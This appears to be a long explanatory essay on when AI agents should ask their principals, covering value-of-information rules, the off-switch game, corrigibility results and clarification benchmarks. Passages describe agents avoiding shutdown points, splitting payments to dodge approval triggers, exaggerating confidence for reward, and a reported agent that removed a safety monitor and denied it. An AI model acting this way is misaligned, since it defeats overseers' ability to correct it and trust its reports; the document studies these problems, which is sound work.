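Users seem to consider a question more carefully when it offers them a real choice. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference may be because plans need changes more often.

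Anthropic responded by having another model review the commands. This "auto mode" blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%, often because it read too much into something the user had said, a mistake that a careful person might not make. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

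### One cut-off for annotators and principals

Suppose again that a wrong return costs $20 and the shopper's answer always settles the matter. The agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is greater than the cost of the question divided by $20.

| The shopper's situation | Cost of a question | Ask when the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the chat window | $0.20 | 1% |
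| Doing something else | $1 | 5% |
| In a meeting | $5 | 25% |

A cut-off set by the labelling budget doesn't reflect the shopper's situation. If the cut-off were 0.30 and an agent also used it for check-ins, the agent would go ahead despite a 29% chance of error. It would accept an expected loss of $5.80 to avoid asking a 20-cent question of a shopper who is waiting in the chat.

In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) compared an uncertainty cut-off with rules that account for the burden of asking. Their program, BusyBody, learned to predict when office workers were too busy to interrupt. It got its training labels by interrupting them to ask whether they were busy, so each label query imposed the same kind of burden as a check-in.

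One version asked whenever its estimated probability that the worker was busy was between 0.25 and 0.75. Two others asked only if the expected improvement in later predictions was worth more than the cost of the interruption, set at $2 for a busy worker and $1 otherwise. One of these two could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted and recall them later. The results are from 37 people over two weeks.

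| Rule for asking | Questions per day | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random times | 21.4 | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty cut-off | 19.7 | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| Value against cost | 16.2 | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| Value against cost, with forgetting and recall | 4.7 | 69.8% | 4.9 |

The last version asked about a quarter as many questions as the uncertainty cut-off, and its predictions were at least as accurate. Most of the reduction came from reusing old answers, since the version that only took the burden of interruptions into account asked nearly as many questions as the uncertainty cut-off. With nine or ten people per rule, the differences in accuracy are uncertain.

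In a survey afterwards, 24 of 36 workers said the system would be better if it asked its questions only during a training phase of a few days. Those whose version had asked the fewest questions were split five to five.

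## Whether some check-ins are owed however certain the agent is

A principal may want an agent to check in even when the agent is certain, because the decision isn't the agent's to make. The reason for checking in so far has been to learn something, which is justified only if the answer is worth more than the interruption. By that standard, an agent that is certain never needs to ask.

An office agent prepares payments to suppliers. It has matched a $4,000 invoice to the order and the delivery note, and it correctly puts the probability that the payment is right at 99.99%. Paying has an expected loss of 40 cents and a question costs the manager $1, so under the value-of-information rule the agent should pay without asking. However, the manager has authorised it only to prepare payments, so it still needs permission to send this one.

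The proof that an answer never has negative value assumed that the agent has the same actions available before and after asking. A request for permission breaks that assumption because a "yes" makes a new action available. A developer could include permission in the formula by attaching a large penalty to unauthorised payments, but the manager's rules, not an uncertainty score, would determine the size of that penalty.

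A manager could have good reasons to withhold this authority from an agent that is almost always right. The manager may have to answer for the company's money, or may know of a dispute with the supplier that isn't in any document. The 99.99% figure may also be wrong. As with the deletions discussed earlier, checking it would take a great many records, while an auditor needs only the records of a single payment to see whether anyone approved it.

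### The off-switch game

Some researchers have tried to derive deference from uncertainty alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

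In a small version of the game, the office agent is deciding whether to renew a software licence. A renewal that the manager wants is worth $100, an unwanted one loses $100, and doing nothing is worth $0. The manager knows whether the renewal is wanted and blocks it if it isn't.

| Agent's probability that the manager wants the renewal | Renew at once | Let the manager decide | Gain from letting the manager decide |
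|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.60 | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| 0.90 | $80 | $90 | $10 |
| 0.99 | $98 | $99 | $1 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. They note that this is the same argument as for the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is worth taking. The gain disappears as the robot becomes certain. If interrupting the manager costs $2, the agent should renew the licence without asking once its confidence passes 98%.

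People also make mistakes. If the manager chooses wrongly 5% of the time and the agent's confidence is 0.99, letting the manager decide is worth $94, compared with $98 for renewing at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

They also study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and let the robot's belief about U be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

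Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π′ is the slope of π, and a correction is a choice that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, like lightning. As σ² shrinks to zero, only the loss remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the normal distribution as unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

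In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, keeping the robot permanently unsure made it more willing to wait but less useful. Its average value to the human was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Useful deference in this theory therefore depends on how well calibrated the agent is.

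### Learning enough to stop deferring

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. The agent defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but the agent could learn it another way and then decide alone.

In the licence example, the agent starts out 60% sure that the manager wants the renewal. Suppose reading the manager's old emails would make it 99% sure either way. Reading them and then acting alone is worth about $59 on average, compared with $60 for letting the manager decide. If reading is free and a question costs more than about $1, the agent does better by reading.

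Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the off switch is the only source of information about what the human wants. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the agent's calibration and which sources of information it has.

If the emails are a good guide, the manager loses almost nothing. The objection is more serious when the agent is sure about the part of its goal that is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns the colour, uncertainty gives it no reason to let anyone stop it. A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*,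 adds that even an agent with permanently wrong goals would try to learn what people want, because the knowledge is useful to it. An agent's good questions during training are therefore weak evidence that it will accept correction later.

### Errors the agent isn't unsure about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove an agent's reason to defer. An agent chooses between a safe route and a risky one whose value depends on θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ but the agent does not. In 10% of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function.

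| Route | Value if θ = 0 | Value if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, as the faulty agent calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty agent is still unsure about θ and treats the human's orders as evidence about it. But it prefers the risky route whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice, including an order to shut down partway. The loss of 50 happens in 5% of cases, so the average would be −0.6 even if every other case earned the maximum of 2.

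Carey then adds code that makes the agent shut down on command, whatever it believes. The human orders the safe route and shuts the agent down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

The override fails if the agent can avoid the point where the human can shut it down. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes even a sound agent shut down when it should be working. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works only if avoiding the shutdown point leaves it worse off, and fails if avoidance brings even a tiny benefit.

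Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that a properly designed agent would stay uncertain about whatever its designers might have got wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this reply some support in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which studies robots that infer a person's preferences from orders. A robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often. One with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, but still achieved more than a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

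They also propose a test for missing features. The robots in one class they studied should nearly always obey their first order, so one that would disobey it is probably missing a feature. They don't recommend obedience for its own sake, because people sometimes give mistaken orders and a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly.

Carey doubts that developers could build such broad uncertainty. The agent would have to be unsure about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Developers would have to use shortcuts, and each one would have to be free of bugs and work in situations they hadn't foreseen. A small, verified shutdown module is a more modest goal, although Carey's own examples show that it isn't enough if the agent can avoid it.

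*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities instead of relying on uncertainty. It proves that, in an adapted one-round off-switch game, these utilities guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown. The developer still has to give the agent those utilities without an error like Carey's reversed sign.

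### What label queries do to deference

Even broad uncertainty shrinks as the manager approves more of the agent's actions. Suppose the manager now lets the payments agent send money when it sees no reason to ask. The agent estimates a 1% chance that it has misunderstood the manager in a way that makes one payment in ten a $10,000 mistake. If the manager would catch any such mistake, showing them a payment is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $10. Each approval makes the misunderstanding less likely, and after 22 approvals in a row, asking is worth less than the $1 it costs.

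If the manager read all 22 requests, the agent has learned what it needed to know and is right to ask less often. But the agent's records would look the same if the manager had stopped reading the requests, in which case the approvals were not evidence at all.

Label queries are meant to reduce uncertainty in this way, and after retraining, the agent stops making the check-ins that depended on that uncertainty. This is harmless if the agent has learned what the principal wants. But the agent may be confidently wrong, as with the "credit me" messages. If its willingness to accept correction depends on the same uncertainty score, it then also has no reason to let the shopper overrule it.

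Labels can't give an agent permission. An agent trained on 500 of the manager's past decisions could learn to predict almost perfectly which payments the manager would approve, but its prediction doesn't mean the manager has approved a payment. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of a user's decision as a decision already made.

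Under the October 2026 edition, a model also shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and preferences it infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A developer who trains an agent on answers to check-ins could apply the same principle by treating a manager's approval of one payment as evidence of what the manager wants, but not as permission for the next payment.

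### Rewards for sounding sure

Using the agent's confidence report to decide whether it may continue creates another problem. Suppose the agent has to ask unless it reports at least 95% confidence. Training gives it a reward of 1 for finishing a task correctly by itself and 0 for failing or handing the task over. To encourage honest reports, the developer also subtracts the Brier penalty described earlier, even when the agent hands the task over.

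An agent with a 60% chance of success earns nothing from the task if it reports 60%. If it reports 95%, it earns 0.6 on average, while its expected penalty rises by only (0.95 − 0.60)² = 0.12. Exaggerating therefore pays. If p is the true chance of success and w is the weight on the penalty, exaggeration pays whenever

p > w · (0.95 − p)²

With a weight of 1, this covers every p from about 0.35 up to 0.95. Raising the weight to 10 narrows the range to between 0.69 and 0.95, but no finite weight eliminates it, because just below the threshold a tiny exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty and still earns the full reward for continuing.

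A better solution is to reward the agent for handing over according to how much that helps the principal. If a right answer is worth 1, the principal always gives one, and the interruption subtracts 0.05, the agent should get 0.95 for asking. An agent that is 60% confident then gets more reward by reporting its confidence honestly than by exaggerating it. The developer could also take the confidence estimate from a separate model that isn't rewarded when the agent finishes a task.

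The evidence for this incentive is indirect. In the experiments described earlier, rewarding models only for right answers made them more overconfident, but their confidence reports didn't determine whether they could continue. The evidence that agents can give false accounts of their own conduct is more direct. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

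A fixed trigger, such as "ask before any payment above $1,000", removes the reward for sounding sure because it doesn't depend on confidence. But it also gives the agent an incentive to avoid the trigger, for example by splitting a $4,000 payment into four. Carey's agents that avoid the off switch have the same kind of incentive. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Model Spec, models must not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

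### Developers' written rules

The Model Spec combines both reasons for asking, and some of its triggers depend on uncertainty. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should seek clarification as needed and check when it expects the person might not endorse the request on reflection. KIberblick adds that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive.

KIberblick describes one of the Spec's examples, which resembles the payments agent. An agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the supplier's bank details have changed. It makes sense to require this check-in however confident the agent is, because a forged invoice can look as convincing as a genuine one, and the agent would be basing its confidence on evidence the fraudster supplied.

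Other rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) don't depend on uncertainty. Models must support oversight, correction and shutdown. They must also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The chain of command, which governs how a model reconciles conflicting instructions, stays fundamentally the same.

Users can waive some of these protections. The new edition moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now change it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it fits the idea that the principal has a right to be asked, since people can usually waive their rights. But a user can't consent for other people whom the side effects might harm.

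OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human oversight. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI adds controls outside the Spec for its always-on agents, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that let users define what an agent may do on its own, and a separate check before it acts.

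Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

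Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Yet in the January 2026 version, Anthropic also asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and this priority shouldn't depend on whether Claude doubts its own judgement. The reasoning about ordinary pauses is closer to the value of information. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, but a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

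### The case against fixed triggers

Fixed triggers can cost more than they save. If the payments agent sends 200 invoices of $4,000 a month and is right 99.99% of the time, approving them all costs the manager $200 and prevents at most $80 of expected losses. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, approval could prevent up to $800. The rule therefore protects against the agent being overconfident, but only if the manager reads the requests, and frequent prompts make that less likely.

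A list of triggers also covers only the cases its writers thought of, and irreversibility is a crude guide to what belongs on it. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails are harmless. A changed formula in a shared spreadsheet might distort a month of orders before anyone notices, even though an agent can reverse the change. Written examples may not help with such cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do when the choice is hard.

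The manager can avoid much of this expense by giving permission in advance. A standing instruction might let the agent pay any known supplier up to $5,000, but require approval for larger amounts, new suppliers and changed bank details. If ten of the 200 invoices need approval, the manager spends $10 a month instead of $200 and has still authorised every payment. The agent has to ask about those ten however certain it is, but it can use its uncertainty to decide whether to ask about the others.

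## How to test whether an agent checks in at the right times

Task success is a poor measure of whether an agent asks at the right times, because an agent that should have asked may guess right, and a needless question rarely ruins a task. Good calibration isn't enough either, even when the agent estimates its chance of completing the whole task, because it can report a low chance of success and still carry on without asking.

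### What to measure

Suppose a shop tests five agents on 100 return requests. In 40 of them, the shopper leaves out something the agent can't look up, and a guess is right half the time. The other 60 requests are complete, and every agent gets those right.

| Agent | Questions on the 40 incomplete messages | Questions on the 60 complete ones | Correct returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80 |
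| Asks only when the message is complete | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Asks when it should, then ignores the answers | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Always asks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Asks only when it should | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Three very different agents score 80, and an agent that checks in with every shopper scores as well as the ideal one. To tell these agents apart, the shop has to count missed check-ins, unnecessary check-ins, and answers the agent didn't use.

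Recall is the share of the necessary check-ins that the agent made, and precision is the share of its questions that were necessary. The agent that always asks has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. Many benchmarks combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 57% for this agent. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 because it penalizes agents that ask about everything. An agent that needs five facts and finds four of them by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but an F1 of 14.5%.

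F1 doesn't account for stakes, so failing to check in before a deletion counts the same as failing to ask about a file name. Precision also depends on how many of the test messages are incomplete. Suppose an agent asks about 90% of incomplete messages and 10% of complete ones. If half of 1,000 test messages are incomplete, its precision is 90%. If only 50 are, it asks 45 necessary questions and 95 needless ones, and its precision is 32%. The false-positive rate, which is the share of complete messages on which the agent asks anything, is 10% in both tests.

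An agent can also ask a question too late. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that gives more credit for asking key questions early. In the usual form of the underlying formula, a task with one key question scores 1 if the agent asks it first and 0.5 if the agent asks it third. That works for *CONTRA*'s tests, where all the questions come before any code. For an agent that works for hours, an evaluator should also record how much work the agent did before each question, since Gulati and colleagues found that answers can lose value as work builds up.

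How an agent words its question affects whether the answer helps. If it asks "Shall I send the replacement, and to which address?", a plain "yes" gives permission but not the address. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of ten models, a "yes" resolved simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time but was far less reliable when the question also asked for something else.

The hardest part is deciding which check-ins were necessary. One could compare when the agent asks with when people doing the same task ask. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) does this for a game in which one player describes a picture and the other draws it. It warns that training a model to ask when people asked may not be the best way to resolve the model's own uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know what "like-for-like" means should ask, even if a clerk who knows the term has no reason to. Most benchmarks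 avoid the problem by hiding a fact that anyone would need to do the task.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how an agent's error rate on the cases it handles alone changes with the share of cases it handles. To draw one, an evaluator ranks the test cases by uncertainty score and removes the most uncertain first. The two forecasters from the first section each got seven answers right and three wrong. The overconfident forecaster's error rate falls from 30% when it handles all ten returns to 12.5% when it handles eight and zero when it handles seven. The constant forecaster's error rate stays at 30% on average, however many returns it hands over.

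The curve lets a developer compare scores without choosing a threshold. It doesn't show whether a threshold set in advance would still work after release, and it usually counts every case the agent hands over as solved. Lemmer and Corso's measure, Deferred Error Volume, drops that assumption. It is the average error over all combinations of two limits: the number of requests for help, from none up to an average of one per task, and the number of times the system may ask about the same task, from one to ten. Lemmer and Corso average over the limits because the best method often changes with the number of requests allowed, so a comparison at a single setting can mislead.

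Both measures suit systems that make one decision per case. If an agent asks a question at its third step, its fourth step may change, so an evaluator can't work out the result by re-sorting old records. The evaluator has to run the agent again or replay it from the same state, as in *Calibration Is Not Control*.

### Paired tasks

Another design pairs a complete task with one that lacks a detail, much as *AgentAbstain* does. If the agent must get both tasks right to earn any credit, it scores zero by always asking or never asking.

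*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests coding agents on incomplete versions of real software problems and separately scores whether they notice that something is missing, ask about it and use the answer. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When the instructions were incomplete and the models asked about them, they performed up to 74% better than without interacting. The models therefore had more trouble noticing that information was missing than getting useful information from the user.

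Pairs can also vary something other than missing information. Each of the 48 pairs in *DelegationBench* changes one feature, such as how much is at stake or whether the agent can undo the action. The benchmark also distinguishes asking for permission, asking for information and refusing, which a count of tasks not carried out would lump together. When the instructions stated the rules explicitly, the models followed them with a balanced accuracy (which weights each type of case equally) of 97.3% to 100%. Their mistakes came when it was unclear what the user had delegated, which supports using standing instructions like the payments manager's.

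*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running software systems. Within a family, the safe action stays the same, but the instructions vary in how clearly they state the aim, the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent should be more careful when more damage is possible, but cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect on the agents.

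Deleting a detail from an instruction may leave an obvious gap, so Trinh and colleagues use gaps that an agent should discover only while working, such as a missing definition of "quick" in a database query about "quick pit stops". To check that the gaps were hidden, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task descriptions without access to the databases, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

The test's instructions can also reveal that details may be missing. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and tells agents to use a question tool for any missing details, though it lets them decide whether they need it. Such a test measures how well an agent finds gaps after a hint that there may be some, but the agent may get no such hint after release.

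### Simulated users and automatic judges

Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a language model to play a user who has the missing facts and reveals them only when asked. Trinh and colleagues use a very restricted version, in which a fixed model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets a prepared answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Every agent can therefore get the same facts, but a sensible question that the designers didn't anticipate counts as needless.

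A simulated user that can answer more freely sounds more natural but can make things up. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. An agent could ask the right question, follow the answer and still fail because the simulated user's answer was wrong.

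The agents were partly at fault. Of the 609 questions they asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. On information-finding tasks, which had most of the omissions, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

Changing how much information the simulated user volunteers can also reverse a result. In the study of question limits described earlier, Zhang and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one question and added a check on whether that question was worth asking. This combination raised reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when users followed the benchmarks' original instructions and volunteered more. Nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic, so Zhang and colleagues recommend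 testing with both.

Another model often judges whether a question was relevant, and its errors make the measured precision and recall less accurate. *ClarEval* (2026) compared a rule-based judge with a language model on 200 questions, and they agreed on 193, but they could still share mistakes. Comparing a judge's labels with people's labels gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues' classifier, which decides whether a message counts as an optional question, agreed with human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Even so, when they replaced the judge of question quality with one from another model family, their method showed a smaller improvement.

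Automatic scoring of actions can fail too. *DelegationBench* found that strictly matching an agent's commands against the expected ones undercounts correct actions, compared with the judgments of human reviewers who didn't know which model they were scoring. To guard against favouritism, *UserSWE* (2026) uses models from two companies to simulate users and judge results, and swaps their roles.

### Comparing agents at the same number of questions

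An agent that asks more questions will usually learn more, so comparing success rates alone favours the agent that asks most. Evaluators can correct for this by giving each agent the same question limit, although some agents may use more of it than others. When Zhang and colleagues added their check to agents with a question limit, average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9, but the agents also asked about 11% fewer questions. Compared with agents that took up the same amount of the user's attention, agents with the check earned 0.2 points more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

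Scores for question quality cover only the questions an agent asked, so they also miss the questions it should have asked. In the shopping tasks, checked agents asked better questions but learned 2.9 percentage points fewer of the shopper's hidden requirements than unchecked agents that asked the same number of questions. This loss showed up only in recall, the share of hidden requirements the agent learned. In a test with three models, requiring the agent to give evidence for each question it dropped cut the loss to 1.4 points and raised reward by 5.2 points.

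Even the order of two agents can depend on the limit. *UserSWE* reports how many of 72 software tasks each agent solved within a given number of turns with the user. After one turn, Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 31.9% and Claude Opus 5 had solved 25.0%. After two turns, Opus 5 was ahead by 56.9% to 47.2%. (Fable 5.1 also refused some tasks.)

### Results for coding agents

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested coding agents on software problems with important details removed. In one set-up, a single agent did the work and decided when to ask. In another, a separate agent watched for missing information while the main agent wrote the code. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the paper, gives these success rates.

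| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions allowed | 54.8% | Not given |
| One agent works and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| A second agent watches for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| All details supplied | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With the second agent, Claude recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 points lost to the missing details. It asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks and solved 66.0% of those. The version that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of the tasks where Claude didn't ask, which implies that it solved only about 44% of the tasks where Claude did. Claude was therefore asking mostly where it needed help.

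Kimi reached the same 69.4% success rate as Claude, but with many more questions. It asked questions on 87% of the tasks, averaging 8.7 on each of those, while Claude averaged 3.1 on the tasks where it asked. Over all tasks, Kimi averaged about 7.6 questions per task and Claude 2.1, a difference the success rates don't show.

The second agent also improved the timing. When Claude worked alone, 44% of its questions came late in the task. With the second agent, 42% came early and 43% in the middle.

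The first version of the paper's abstract described the two-agent system's uncertainty as well calibrated. The revised abstract describes its information-seeking behaviour as well calibrated, which fits the results better. The results show that the system asked more when tasks were harder, but they don't show that it could accurately estimate the probability of failure.

Fang and colleagues repeated the two-agent method with newer models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each method could ask up to five questions, and GPT-4o judged whether they matched a list of key questions. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5. Success is the share of incomplete tasks where the final program passed its tests.

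| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 59.3% | 15.1% | 24.1% | 62.5% |
| Edwards and Schuster's method | 34.3% | 20.3% | 25.5% | 63.7% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 50.2% | 36.7% | 42.4% | 64.6% |

CONTRA's F1 was 18 points higher than the unaided model's, but its success rate was only 2 points higher. A developer who looked only at success rates might conclude that the methods were much the same. The best method still missed more than 60% of the key questions.

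CONTRA, Fang and colleagues' own method, tests whether the answer to a question would change what the program does before asking it. It first lists possible questions with two plausible answers to each, and drops those that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups reliably give different outputs on at least one input. ClarifyGPT also compares programs, but it writes them all from the original instructions, so they may disagree because one has a bug. This helps explain the needless questions.

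The test can miss a difference that shows up only on inputs nobody tried. With GPT-5-mini, removing it raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9% but lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0%.

An agent that asks few needless questions may be asking too few questions overall. In a separate comparison, Fang and colleagues ran the small open model Qwen3.8-27B inside Claude Code and inside OpenHands, another coding tool. The model asked questions on only 5% of the complete tasks in Claude Code, compared with 32.5% in OpenHands. But in Claude Code it also asked only 6% of the key questions on the incomplete tasks. CONTRA also asked questions on 5% of the complete tasks, but it asked 21% of the key questions on the incomplete ones.

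### Newer scores on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, HiL-Bench, has 300 software engineering and database query tasks, each with three to five gaps. An agent has to fill every gap to pass. If it found each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all four in only 41% of attempts.

In April 2026, models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts from the start, but at most 39% in either subject when they had to ask for missing facts. Having to ask lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 91% to 39% on database queries and from 69% to 9% on software engineering. Scores have risen much higher since then. The table shows some results from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026. They appear to be success rates within three attempts for both subjects combined.

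| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% ± 4.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% ± 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% ± 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% ± 5.6 |

The top three are too close to rank. Opus 4.6 had a combined score of 24% in April, so the test has probably changed since then, and comparisons within the current table are safer than comparisons with April's scores. Even within the current table, Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6.

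Since an agent can't pass without finding the missing facts, the best models must now miss far fewer necessary check-ins. Success rates don't show whether they also ask fewer needless questions, because a task counts as solved no matter how many questions the agent asked. Scale Labs also measures F1, which can differ between models with similar success rates. In earlier results, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 both solved about 20% of the tasks, but Gemini's F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%. Gemini found more of the missing facts, while GLM more often solved the task with the facts it had.

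### What happens in real use

Benchmark designers choose in advance which facts are missing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examined real use in about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

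In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches, at 35% of stops. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups. The last two groups make up nearly a quarter of the total, and an agent could need credentials or approval even if it were certain what to do.

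Anthropic sees the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments and asking needless questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work, could also affect how often it stops.

Session records don't show missed check-ins directly, because an unstated guess looks like ordinary work. User interruptions can help find them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude in 32% of cases, and Claude might have avoided some of these by asking earlier. An evaluator could review a random sample of such interruptions, along with a sample of sessions without any interruption, since users don't notice every wrong guess.

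Fang and colleagues tried a related check on 40 coding tasks. One model listed the decisions that Claude Code mentioned in its final report, and another looked for decisions in the code without seeing the report. Together they found 262 decisions, including 116 that only the second model identified. Not all of those 116 needed a question, but a user who read only the report wouldn't have known about them.

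An agent could also run into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and not mention it. A test of check-ins should therefore include tasks that the agent can't finish as instructed, and score both whether it stops and what it tells the user.

### A proposed experiment on sharing a score

None of these tests shows whether the score that chooses training labels should also trigger check-ins. An experiment could answer this by trying every combination of a score for choosing labels and a score for triggering check-ins. The design below is a proposal, not a published study.

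The returns agent is a good subject because each message needs one decision and the shop can find out what the shopper wanted. The experiment ranks messages in four ways: at random, by total uncertainty, by epistemic uncertainty and by expected error reduction. Any of the four can be used to choose which messages to label, and any can be used to trigger check-ins, so there are 16 combinations.

1. Start with a large pool of messages whose answers the shop already has, and hide the answers.
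2. Use each ranking to choose 500 labels in ten batches of 50, retraining the agent after each batch. Repeat this with five random starting points, which produces 20 trained agents.
3. Freeze the agents. For each agent and each check-in score, use a fresh random sample to find the threshold at which the agent would ask about 10% of messages.
4. Test every combination on the same 10,000 new messages. When an agent asks, give it the answer that the shopper really gave.
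5. Subtract $20 for each wrong return and $1 for each question.
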